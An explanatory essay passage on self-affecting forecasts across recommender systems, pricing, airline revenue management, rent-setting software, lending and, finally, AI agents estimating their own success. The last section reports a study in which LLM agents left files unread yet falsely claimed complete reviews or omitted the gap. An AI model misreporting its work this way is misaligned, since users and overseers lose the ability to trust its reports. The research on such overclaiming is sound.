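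*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated a platform that keeps retraining on such clicks. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items appeared in every round. Users chose one item per round, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was on their list. An item in tenth place had to be about six times as attractive as one in first place to be chosen over it.

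The researchers tested four common types of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to users' tastes, one used friends' choices, and one inferred tastes from patterns in everyone's past choices. They compared these with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on users' true tastes. In one version they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and observed another 50. In the other they retrained it in each of 90 rounds.

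To measure how alike people's choices became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar, then calculated what share of the items chosen by either user had been chosen by both. After a single training, this overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then returned to it. With repeated training, all four recommenders made users' choices more alike than ideal recommendations did. The difference kept growing, but users didn't get items they liked better. Users who benefited least from the recommendations also tended to have choices most like their partner's.

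Tastes were fixed, so this convergence arose because the platform failed to separate what people liked from what it had shown them. The same failure affects tests of new recommenders on old records. Chaney and colleagues point out that such tests favour algorithms similar to the one that produced the records. For instance, a popularity-based recommender will look accurate on data from a film site that has always recommended popular films.

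### Recommendations that change tastes

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) let tastes change as well. Their simulated user saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The initial chance of a click ranged from 27% to 73% across items. For some items, each click increased the user's interest and each showing without a click reduced it. For others, the effects were reversed. The size of the change also varied by item.

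Once the chance of a click on an item of the first kind exceeds one half, repeated showings raise it further. For example, if a site keeps showing an item that starts with a 73% chance of a click and has the largest step size in the simulation, that chance rises to roughly 95% after about 280 showings.

One of the five algorithms, the "oracle", knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the five items that interested the user most. Its click forecasts were therefore perfectly calibrated at every step, yet it changed the user's interests faster than two algorithms that had to learn them from clicks. Only an algorithm that chose the items with the largest step sizes changed them faster. Random recommendations changed them most slowly but still pushed them towards extremes. Under every algorithm except the random one, the items shown soon narrowed to the five that most strengthened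 the user's interest.

These results depend on the rule that clicks strengthen interest without limit. If people tire of what they have already seen, as they often do, interest could settle. Jiang and colleagues show that in a simple linear version of their model, interest stays bounded when high interest tends to fall back.

A platform that plans ahead has a reason to change people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this in a simulation where users with certain tastes made more predictable choices. A recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time drove users strongly away from their original tastes and towards a single region of possible tastes. A recommender that maximised immediate engagement had a weaker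 effect of the same kind.

The researchers then added a penalty. They scored each recommended item by how much the user would have enjoyed it with their original tastes, and also with the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They call the second set natural preferences. The penalised recommender gave equal weight to these two scores and to engagement under the user's current tastes. The average results were:

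| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. Without the penalty, users were highly engaged with items they would have slightly disliked if their tastes had not changed.

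A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past recommendations and choices, and to predict how they would change under a new recommender. This model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the damage, scoring the unpenalised recommender at 2.05 under natural preferences when the true score was −1.09. The model also relies on an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, which would be difficult to get right for real people.

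Deciding which tastes should count is harder. If the standard is a person's original tastes, a listener who comes to love jazz through a music service counts as a problem. Natural preferences allow for change, but they rely on a random feed as a stand-in for the ideal, which for Carroll and colleagues is how tastes would develop if people could consider everything available. A random feed from a catalogue full of football would still show people a lot of football. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that by "preferences" they mean whatever explains a person's choices at the moment. This measure misses the longer-term preference of someone who keeps watching videos at 3 a.m. but wishes they could stop.

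### How much a platform can steer people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far a company can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Let z(u) be what person u does now, and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the company took action f, such as deploying a new ranking. Performative power is

P = max over f of the average over all u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

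where dist measures how different the two behaviours are. For example, it could be the difference in hours spent watching a certain kind of video. The same definition can apply to the people who make the videos, who may change their length or subject to suit the algorithm.

Hardt and colleagues use it to separate learning from steering. A platform that learns takes behaviour as given and fits a model to past data. A platform that steers also tries to produce behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. If L is the most that the loss can change when behaviour changes by one unit, then

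PR(learning) ≤ PR(optimal) + 4LP,

where PR is a model's loss after people have reacted to it. When P is small, a company can gain little by steering, so it does nearly as well by simply predicting.

In one theoretical model, a company has more power when it can tailor decisions to each person, and less when people have alternatives to its service. When two companies offer perfect substitutes, each one's power falls to zero. With many small companies, the market approaches a performatively stable model because no single company can change the data much. If the companies colluded, they could choose the performatively optimal model. Real platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, since people's friends, playlists and habits tie them to one.

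Measuring the effect of any one action gives a lower limit on P. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the search experiment to do this, using a browser extension that randomly rearranged or hid parts of the page before it appeared. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, nearly all on Google. Swapping the first and third results reduced the top result's share of clicks by 27 percentage points, so Google's power over whether people click on that result is at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

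The researchers had in mind a 2017 antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, which appeared in prominent boxes while rival services moved down the results. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and adding ads and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66%. This figure is less certain than the others because only 3.2% of the recorded clicks came from such searches. The researchers had also recruited the participants personally. However, the Commission had found an effect of similar size in Britain for a move of two places.

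The experiment measured how position affects clicks on the same page. Its design assumed that rearranging a page would not affect a person's later searches, so it can't show whether rankings change tastes.

### Evidence from working platforms

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) followed the loop further in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, which reports a field experiment on a large short-video platform. To reduce late-night use, the platform ranked short videos of celebrities encouraging people to go to bed higher between 1 and 5 a.m. It did this for a randomly chosen group of users and compared them with everyone else in the experiment.

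During the campaign week, late-night use in the chosen group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended. The researchers' explanation is that the platform had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity content and rarely showed them any, so it got little evidence that its estimate was wrong. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the algorithm then recommended more celebrity videos.

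Random assignment makes this good evidence that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain, because the videos could also have given people a new taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues support their account with records of which kinds of video people were shown afterwards and how they responded. If their account is right, the campaign corrected the algorithm's forecasts and so defeated its own purpose. A test that ended with the campaign would have missed the weeks of extra use that followed.

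Other studies find weaker loops, or none in the expected direction. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes earlier work in which YouTube's recommendations pulled users away from extreme content, although another study found that the site recommended videos that matched partisan users' politics. Most of these audits considered only activity on YouTube, but its recommendations can also draw on browsing elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook which found that people's own choices limited the political views they saw more than the algorithm did.

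These findings don't contradict the simulations, which show what happens if clicks strengthen interest or if a platform retrains carelessly, but they suggest that we can't assume either condition holds on real platforms. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that field studies capture real behaviour but usually only for short periods, while simulations can run for as long as researchers like but depend on their assumptions. A study that lasts a few weeks could easily miss a slow change in tastes over several years.

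### Exploration and weighting

The usual defence against misleading click data is random exploration, which means sometimes showing items that the model wouldn't have chosen. In the example of the two articles, swapping them for a random tenth of visitors would soon show that they are equally appealing. Exploration also gives the platform data on items it had never shown, whose outcomes would otherwise be missing, like those of refused loan applicants.

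Exploration reduces clicks. If a site's usual choices get a click rate of 3% and random ones get 1%, making 5% of choices at random lowers the overall rate to 2.9%. The time exploration takes can be a more serious problem. Measuring a 2% click rate to within a standard error of a quarter of a point takes about 3,100 showings, so a platform with 10,000 ads would need 31 million. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) found that customers contacted too few of the professionals on the second and third pages of results to measure the difference between neighbouring positions in a reasonable time. Users may also notice poor results. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, an experiment on Bing during the Google Shopping investigation had to stop after a week for this reason.

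Weighting makes better use of the data a platform already has. The platform weights each showing by the inverse of its probability, as in the corrected police records. Suppose half of 1,000 visitors like cooking and click on 20% of the cooking videos they see, while the others click on 4%. The platform shows a cooking video to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and gets 92 clicks from 500 showings, a rate of 18.4%. If it divides each click by that visitor's chance of being shown the video, the total is 90/0.9 + 2/0.1 = 120 clicks per 1,000 visitors, or 12%, which is the correct rate if every visitor were shown the video.

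In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make simulated users' choices both less alike and more satisfying. But weighting requires the platform to have recorded how likely each item was to be shown, and it gives no information about items that had no chance of appearing. Estimates for rarely shown items are also unreliable, because each click on an item with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing counts a thousand times.

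Neither random exploration nor weighting removes maximisation bias. If ten ads all have a 2% click rate and each is shown at random 3,100 times, the highest estimate will still be too high by nearly 0.4 percentage points on average. Weighting can make the bias worse by adding noise to the estimates, which leads to larger overestimates among the items chosen. A platform that uses either method therefore still needs a correction like the one Fan and colleagues propose.

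Neither method can account for changed tastes either, since even randomly chosen showings reach people whose tastes earlier recommendations helped form. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, adding a little randomness to the oracle's choices made interests change faster, because it uncovered items that strengthened interest more quickly, while adding more randomness slowed the change. The most effective remedy combined continuous exploration with a steady supply of new items, so that no item appeared too often. To measure how recommendations change tastes, a platform would have to keep randomly chosen groups of people on different recommenders for a long time.

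Platforms could also let people correct the system. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a political news recommender that showed users the interests and political leanings it had inferred from their behaviour and let them ask for more articles on a topic or from a political viewpoint. Compared with an ordinary interface, this helped people realise that they were in a filter bubble, a feed that mostly reinforces what they already believe. The effect on what they read varied with their preferences.

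## Prices set by demand forecasts

A seller who sets a price from a demand forecast finds out how many people buy at that price, but not how many would have bought at another. The forecast can therefore be right about every sale the seller observes and still lead to the wrong price.

Suppose a shop would sell 10 − p units a day at a price of p dollars, and the goods cost it nothing. Its revenue is p(10 − p), which is highest at $5, where it sells 5 units and earns $25. But the shop wrongly believes that raising the price by a dollar loses two sales a day instead of one. So it forecasts sales of a − 2p, and each day it adjusts a to fit the latest sales. For each value of a, the forecast revenue is highest at a price of a/4.

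If the shop starts at the best price, $5, it sells 5 units, sets a to 15 and cuts the price to $3.75. There it sells 6.25 units, so a falls to 13.75 and the next price is $3.44. The price settles at $3.33, where a is 13.33. The shop's final forecasts look like this:

| Price | Forecast sales | Actual sales | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 | $22.20 | $22.20 |
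| $4 | 5.33 | 6 | $21.30 | $24 |
| $5 | 3.33 | 5 | $16.70 | $25 |

The shop only tests the price in the first row, where its forecast is perfect. The model is performatively stable, since refitting it to the resulting sales doesn't change it. A shop that made the opposite mistake and believed each extra dollar loses only half a sale would settle at $6.67 and also earn $22.20.

### Learning how price affects sales

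The shop could also estimate the slope. If sales followed the line exactly, two different prices would be enough, but real sales vary from day to day. Suppose the shop sells 7.5 units at $3 and 5.5 at $4, when the averages at those prices are 7 and 6. The line through these two results again has a slope of 2, and the shop moves to a price of about $3.40. As it keeps charging that price, it learns very accurately how much it sells there but almost nothing about the slope.

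The standard error of the estimated slope is

σ / √Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where σ is the typical daily variation in sales, the pᵢ are the prices charged so far and p̄ is their average. Once the price settles, the sum almost stops growing, so the error almost stops shrinking. Researchers who study pricing call this incomplete learning.

The remedy is to keep varying the price on purpose. If the shop charges δ dollars above its usual price on half of the days and δ below it on the others, it loses an average of δ² dollars in revenue a day. After n days, the standard error of the slope is σ/(δ√n). If σ is one unit and δ is $0.50, 400 days reduce the standard error to 0.1 and cost $100 in total. Varying the price by $0.25 instead costs a quarter as much per day but takes four times as long to reach the same accuracy, so the total cost is the same.

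The shop stuck at $3.33 loses $2.78 a day, so better pricing would repay the $100 in about 36 days. A shop at $4.80 loses only $0.04 a day and would need nearly seven years, but neither shop knows in advance which case it is in. A sensible compromise is to shrink the variation over time without ever stopping it. If δ² shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of days so far, the average daily cost approaches zero while the estimate of the slope keeps improving.

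All of this assumes that customers don't react to the experiment. If they learn to wait for cheap days and stock up, sales will look more sensitive to price than they would be under a lasting change.

### Airline fares that spiral down

Airlines sell similar seats at different fares, and an airline's choice of what to offer affects the sales from which it forecasts. To keep seats for people who will pay full fare, it stops selling discount tickets when a certain number of seats, called the protection level, remain unsold. The usual method, Littlewood's rule, sets the protection level ℓ so that

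P(D ≤ ℓ) = 1 − f₂/f₁,

where D is the demand for full-fare tickets, f₁ is the full fare and f₂ the discount fare. With fares of $100 and $70, the airline goes on protecting seats as long as each has at least a 70% chance of selling at full fare.

D depends on ℓ, although the rule treats it as a fact about the market, because many travellers buy a discount ticket if they can and pay full fare only if they must. Suppose 90 people want to fly on a plane with 100 seats. Of every ten who arrive, two will buy only full-fare tickets and eight will take a discount ticket if there is one. With no randomness in demand, the rule is to protect as many seats as the forecast number of full-fare sales.

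1. The airline protects 90 seats, so discount tickets are on sale to the first ten customers. Eight of them buy one, and the other 82 passengers pay full fare.
2. The airline now forecasts 82 full-fare sales and protects 82 seats. Discount tickets are on sale to the first 18 customers, about 14 buy one, and only about 76 passengers pay full fare.
3. The next forecast is 76, followed by about 70, 66 and 63. Each time, the airline releases more discount seats because fewer people paid full fare on the previous flight.
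4. The forecasts approach 50. When the airline protects 50 seats, it sells exactly 50 full-fare tickets.

The forecasts become more accurate as revenue falls from $8,760 on the first flight to $7,800. Protecting every seat would have brought in $9,000. This is the same process as the bank's retraining, with a slope of 0.8.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this problem, which some airline staff already knew about. An earlier conference version (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) simulates random demand for 100 seats, with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who want only discount tickets arrive first, then 50 who would take either, then 50 who want only full fare. The best protection level, meaning the number of seats reserved for full-fare sales, is 95. The airline's model leaves out the middle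 group and assumes 75 customers of each of the other kinds, which leads to a level of 70.

That mistake alone loses little revenue, with about 91 expected compared with about 96 at the best level. But if the airline starts at a level of 100 and updates it after each flight using full-fare sales, the level falls towards the worst possible value, where expected revenue is only about 71. This happened in all ten simulated runs shown. The airline would have earned more by keeping its wrong model and ignoring the data. Discount buyers nearly always fill the unprotected seats first, so full-fare sales hardly ever exceed the number of protected seats, and the airline almost never sees evidence for protecting more.

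Kleywegt and colleagues point out that "demand for full-fare tickets" isn't well defined when customers choose from what is on sale. An airline could instead forecast how many people will buy each ticket under each set of available fares. To check this conditional forecast, the airline would again have to vary the fares it offers.

### Homes whose owners accept the offer

A company that buys homes to resell them has a different problem, because the owners decide which of its valuations lead to purchases. Suppose it values 1,000 homes and offers each owner exactly its valuation. Half of the valuations are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so they are right on average. Owners know their homes better than the company does, so 60% accept when the offer is too high but only 20% when it is too low. The company buys 300 overvalued homes and 100 undervalued ones, and overpays by an average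 of $10,000 per home.

This resembles the overestimation of the ad that a platform chooses, except that here the homeowner chooses whether to sell. Economists call this adverse selection. Cutting every offer by $10,000 may not be enough to break even, since the owners of undervalued homes would be the first to refuse the lower offers. The company needs to forecast what a home is worth given that its owner has accepted the offer.

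Zillow, an American property website, closed its home-buying programme in 2021. Adverse selection is a natural explanation, but it is an inference. A company that expected the whole market to rise faster than it did would also overpay, even if owners accepted offers at random. Telling the two apart would require comparing the company's valuation errors on the homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners refused its offer and soon sold to someone else. Adverse selection would make valuations too high mainly for the homes it bought, while a mistaken market forecast would make them too high for both groups.

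### Sellers whose experiments coincide

A single seller who tries enough prices will eventually find the best one. With several sellers, even constant experimenting can lead to the wrong price, as Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, found in simulations of two competing sellers. Each seller's sales were

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price.

If both sellers understood the market and competed, they would charge 0.40. If they colluded to maximise their joint profit, they would charge 0.80.

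Neither seller's algorithm took account of the rival's price. Each used a standard method called UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which gives every possible price a score,

average profit at that price + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current round and n is the number of times the seller has tried the price. The algorithm always charges the price with the highest score. The second term is large for prices it has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring them. A monopolist who uses this method is guaranteed to find the most profitable price in the long run, whatever the shape of demand.

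The main simulations used a refined version of the method and ran for two million rounds. When profits varied a lot at random, the two sellers ended up with a median price of 0.47, close to the competitive level. When profits varied little, the median was 0.75, close to the collusive level. The algorithms did not communicate or observe each other's prices.

This happened because their experiments had become correlated. If both prices always move together, a seller's sales appear to follow 0.48 − 0.3p. The estimated slope is −0.3 instead of −0.9, so customers seem much less sensitive to price than they are, and the best price seems to be 0.80. At that price each seller earns 0.192, as its model predicts. The model also predicts a profit of 0.170 at a price of 0.53, but a seller that cut its price to 0.53 while the rival stayed at 0.80 would earn 0.256.

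Hansen and colleagues proved that the correlation can arise in a simple case with two prices, high and low, and no randomness in demand. Each seller tries each price once in the first two rounds. Whether the sellers choose the same price in both rounds or opposite prices in both, they end up with identical records. Because their algorithms are also identical, they make the same choices from then on. They therefore compare only "both high" with "both low", and since "both high" is more profitable, the share of rounds with the low price shrinks to zero.

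Random variation in profits breaks this pattern by giving the sellers different records, and so does randomness in the algorithms. When each seller charged a randomly chosen price in 1% of rounds and otherwise the price with the best record, the median price stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every level of variation in profits. An experiment's usefulness therefore depends on how it relates to other sellers' experiments as well as on how much the price varies.

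The evidence from real markets is only suggestive. Hansen and colleagues re-analysed prices of 830 best-selling products on Amazon from 2014 and 2015. For products whose demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the top two sellers' prices tended to move together more closely and to be higher relative to other sellers' prices. This fits the simulations, but the researchers could not see the sellers' algorithms, sales or costs. Sellers facing the same wholesale prices would also change their prices together.

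### Rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, makes pricing software that recommends rents to many competing landlords. As Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, renters began filing class actions in late 2022, accusing RealPage of helping landlords collude on rents. They also sued about 50 of the biggest landlords and property managers. The federal government sued in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025.

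The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) describes three of the software's forecasting models. One predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a flat. The other two predict whether a current tenant will renew, one before the landlord approves a new rent and one after. The last model forecasts renewal at a particular rent, which is what a landlord needs to choose between rents, provided the model is also accurate for rents the landlord hasn't charged.

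Data from other buildings could help with that, because other landlords charge different rents. But if those landlords follow the same software's recommendations, their rents may rise together. Tenants offered a higher rent then stay because nearby buildings cost more too. A model trained on their renewals could overestimate how much rent tenants will tolerate, because these tenants had nowhere cheaper to go. This is the mechanism from the simulations applied to rents, but the settlements do not establish that it happened.

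Under the federal settlement, RealPage must stop using other owners' private data when it generates recommendations. It may still train models on such data if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases, but it may use the rents only to train the model that predicts renewals after a landlord has approved an offer. If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move from the previous day's, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases.

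These rules address information sharing between competitors. They would not prevent the outcome that Hansen and colleagues found, because the sellers in that study shared no information. A lesser-known term that comes closer to preventing it covers the artificial demand curves, built without private data, that RealPage sometimes uses. RealPage may no longer use the same curve for different owners in the same urban area, which removes one reason for competing landlords' rents to move together.

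The main cases have ended without a ruling on the facts. A federal court approved the government's settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). In October another court approved the renters' settlements, worth $359,925,000. They cover people who rented from landlords with a RealPage licence between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

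Some claims against RealPage continue. A group of states told the court that the federal settlement does not resolve their own case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the District of Columbia's lawsuit, the judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

The settlements therefore can't show how much the software raised rents, if it did. Higher rents in buildings that use it would not answer the question either, because landlords might buy the software mainly where demand is growing, and a better forecast can raise one building's rent without affecting its competitors. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare how rents changed in areas where many landlords adopted the software with how they changed in similar areas where few did.

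### Lenders that compete for borrowers

Competing lenders also change each other's data, even if no borrower's behaviour changes. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) models two banks that each choose between a lenient and a strict policy. The lenient policy has a low credit-score cutoff and a high interest rate, while the strict policy has a high cutoff and a low rate. Borrowers who qualify at both banks choose the lower rate, or choose at random if the rates are equal.

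In a version with invented numbers, 100 borrowers have strong credit and default 2% of the time, and 100 have weaker credit and default 8% of the time. A bank earns $5,000 on a strong borrower at the high rate and $4,000 at the low rate. It earns $2,500 on a weaker borrower, whom only a lenient bank accepts.

| Policies | Lenient bank earns | Strict bank earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both lenient | $375,000 each | – |
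| One of each | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Both strict | – | $200,000 each |

When both banks are lenient, each has a default rate of 5%. If one becomes strict, it attracts all the strong borrowers, and the other bank's default rate rises to 8%. A forecast of 5% for the lenient bank's average borrower is now wrong, even though neither that bank's policy nor any borrower's risk has changed. The bank's distribution map therefore depends on its rival's policy as well as its own. Separate forecasts for strong and weaker borrowers would stay accurate, but the bank would still have to predict how many of each it will get.

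Wang and colleagues assume that each bank chooses a policy at random and gradually shifts probability towards the one that earns more against the rival's current probabilities. They prove that these probabilities converge in almost every game of this kind, though in some cases only if the shifts are small enough. With the numbers above, any difference between the banks' starting probabilities leads to one strict bank and one lenient one. If the banks start with the same probabilities, each ends up lenient two thirds of the time. If a weaker borrower earned a bank only $1,500, both banks would become strict and weaker borrowers would get no loans.

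This is a small theoretical game, and it assumes that the banks know what each policy would earn. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies a more general model in which several decision makers predict the same outcome. It proves that the system can go from stability to instability and then to chaos if they update their models too aggressively.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) describes how such learners affect one another with a grid of coefficients aᵢⱼ, which measure how much learner j's deployed model disturbs learner i's training. A lender that experiments only with its own forecasts measures only its own diagonal entry aᵢᵢ, the effect of its model on itself. Suppose two lenders serve the same borrowers, and each percentage point added to either lender's forecast raises the default rate by 0.6 points. Each lender would measure a feedback of 0.6 and expect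 retraining to settle. But if both retrain together from the same starting forecast, the combined feedback is 1.2, and their forecasts keep rising.

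## AI agents that estimate their own success

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for instance by editing files and running programs. Its users often ask it to forecast the result of its own work, whereas the banks, hospitals and shops in the earlier examples forecast what other people would do. If an agent estimates an 80% chance that it will fix a software bug, its later steps affect whether the bug gets fixed.

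Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines this kind of confidence as the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, given the history so far:

cₜ = P(Y = 1 | hₜ).

Here cₜ is the confidence stated at step t, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The history hₜ contains the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and their results. Hathidara uses the final result rather than the correctness of the next step because a long task can have many good routes, so there may be no single correct next step.

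The probability depends on what happens after step t, which the formula leaves out. Suppose an agent has written a fix for a program. With the same history up to that point, the fix has a 60% chance of being right if it is left as it stands, 80% if the agent runs all the program's tests and repairs the faults they reveal, and 95% if a programmer reviews it.

A model's "chance of success" also depends on how many attempts are counted. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave a small model, Tmax-9B, 100 command-line tasks. It succeeded on 55% of single attempts, but it solved 84% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts.

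People may also react to the agent's stated confidence. Suppose the agent can't run the tests, and the programmer reviews its fix only if it states a confidence below 70%. The fix has a 60% chance of success without a review and a 95% chance with one. As with the machine and its maintenance crew, no number the agent could state would match the resulting chance of success.

Researchers can state some of these conditions in the question. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents how likely they were to succeed within a budget of 70 tool calls (uses of a tool such as a file editor), so the forecasts apply only to that budget.

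### When confidence affects the result

Confidence can also change the outcome even if no one else hears it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves published two cases in 2013. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his confidence that he will make it is x, his chance of making it is also x. In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who don't expect it, and she can't hide what she expects. If her confidence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x.

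| Confidence | Leap: chance of success | Leap: average squared error | Promotion: chance of success | Promotion: average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 | 20% | 0.52 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% | 1 |

In Leap, every level of confidence is self-consistent, so a reliability table could never show Bob to be wrong. Squared error is lowest at the two extremes, and it is the same whether he is certain of falling or certain of landing safely. In Promotion, only 50% confidence is self-consistent, and it also has the lowest squared error. But Alice would have a better chance of promotion if she underestimated it.

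Suvarna and colleagues want agents to use their estimates to decide how many steps to spend on a task, how much to think and when to call in a stronger model. An agent would resemble Bob if it worked hard on tasks it expected to solve and gave up on the rest, or Alice if it skipped its tests when it was confident. Real agents probably won't follow either straight line exactly.

Greaves used cases like these to challenge the view that rational beliefs are the ones that best serve accuracy. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend that view and discuss a third case. Emily can see a child in front of her, and ten more children are waiting in a summerhouse. If her confidence that the first child is there is x, each of the others will come out with a chance of 1 − 0.5x. If she is certain of what she sees, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming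 out, and her expected total squared error is at least 2.5. If she could convince herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten would come out, and her error could be as low as 1.

Konek and Levinstein answer that adopting a belief is an act, which we judge by its effects, while the belief itself should be judged by how well it fits the world. Emily's denial would therefore be irrational as a belief, even though adopting it would be effective. By the standard of fit, any level of confidence is acceptable in Leap, and only 50% is acceptable in Promotion. But training that rewards an agent for its total accuracy rewards the effects of adopting a belief, so it could teach the agent to adopt irrational beliefs like Emily's when they raise that total.

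### Predicting one's own choices

An agent's success depends partly on what it chooses to do, and philosophers disagree about whether someone can assign probabilities to their options while still choosing among them. Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that they can't, and Wolfgang Spohn shares this view.

Liu and Price (2019) set out the main argument in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. They use Frank Ramsey's theory, which measures a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take a train, and someone offers her a bet that pays $50 if she takes the train and costs her $1 if she doesn't. If the bet were about a stranger, accepting it would show that she thought the stranger had at least a 2% chance of taking the train. But she can accept this bet and then take the train. The bet just adds $50 to one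 of her options, so her answer reflects her preferences rather than how likely she thinks she is to take the train.

Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* examines these arguments critically. According to Liu and Price, he accepts that such bets fail to measure a probability but denies that this makes the probability impossible. The philosopher James Joyce also thinks these probabilities are hard to measure but not incoherent. In his account, people become more confident that they will choose an option as it starts to look better to them, and the evidence supports this confidence because beliefs about one's own decisions tend to be self-fulfilling. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* rebuts many of the arguments on Levi's side and suggests several uses for such probabilities.

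Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Ramsey would use the word "intention" for what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief. Both sides can accept that a person making a decision may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. Joyce also agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

The restriction applies only to the choice being made now. Ramsey allowed that people can ask whether they will keep up a course of action, if they think of their future self as they would of another person. An observer can also assign a probability to someone's choice while that person is deciding. Liu and Price imagine a phone assistant that predicts its owner's choices from past purchases and restaurant bookings. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), a short philosophical note, separately claims that even full information would not always let an observer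 predict the choice of a free agent, such as someone who hears every prediction and does the opposite.

Suppose the agent working on the software bug has a 90% chance of success if it runs the tests and a 50% chance if it doesn't. An observer who has seen it run the tests on three quarters of past jobs would put its chance of success at 80%. The agent has no reason to give that number while it is deciding whether to run the tests, because it can decide to run them and then say 90%.

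The agent's confidence therefore combines evidence about the world (the 90% and the 50%) with a plan to run the tests, which becomes a commitment if someone relies on it. Konek and Levinstein illustrate the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. An agent that promises to run the tests and doesn't makes the same kind of mistake as the shopper.

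An agent needs evidence that it will carry out its plans for later steps, because agents often fail to do so. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's final report either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that made the false claim missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

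### Estimates before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of success made at different stages of the same work. It used 100 difficult programming tasks whose solutions changed an average of 107 lines of code. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read files but could not change anything, so its estimates did not affect the work.

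| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Afterwards | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Afterwards, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

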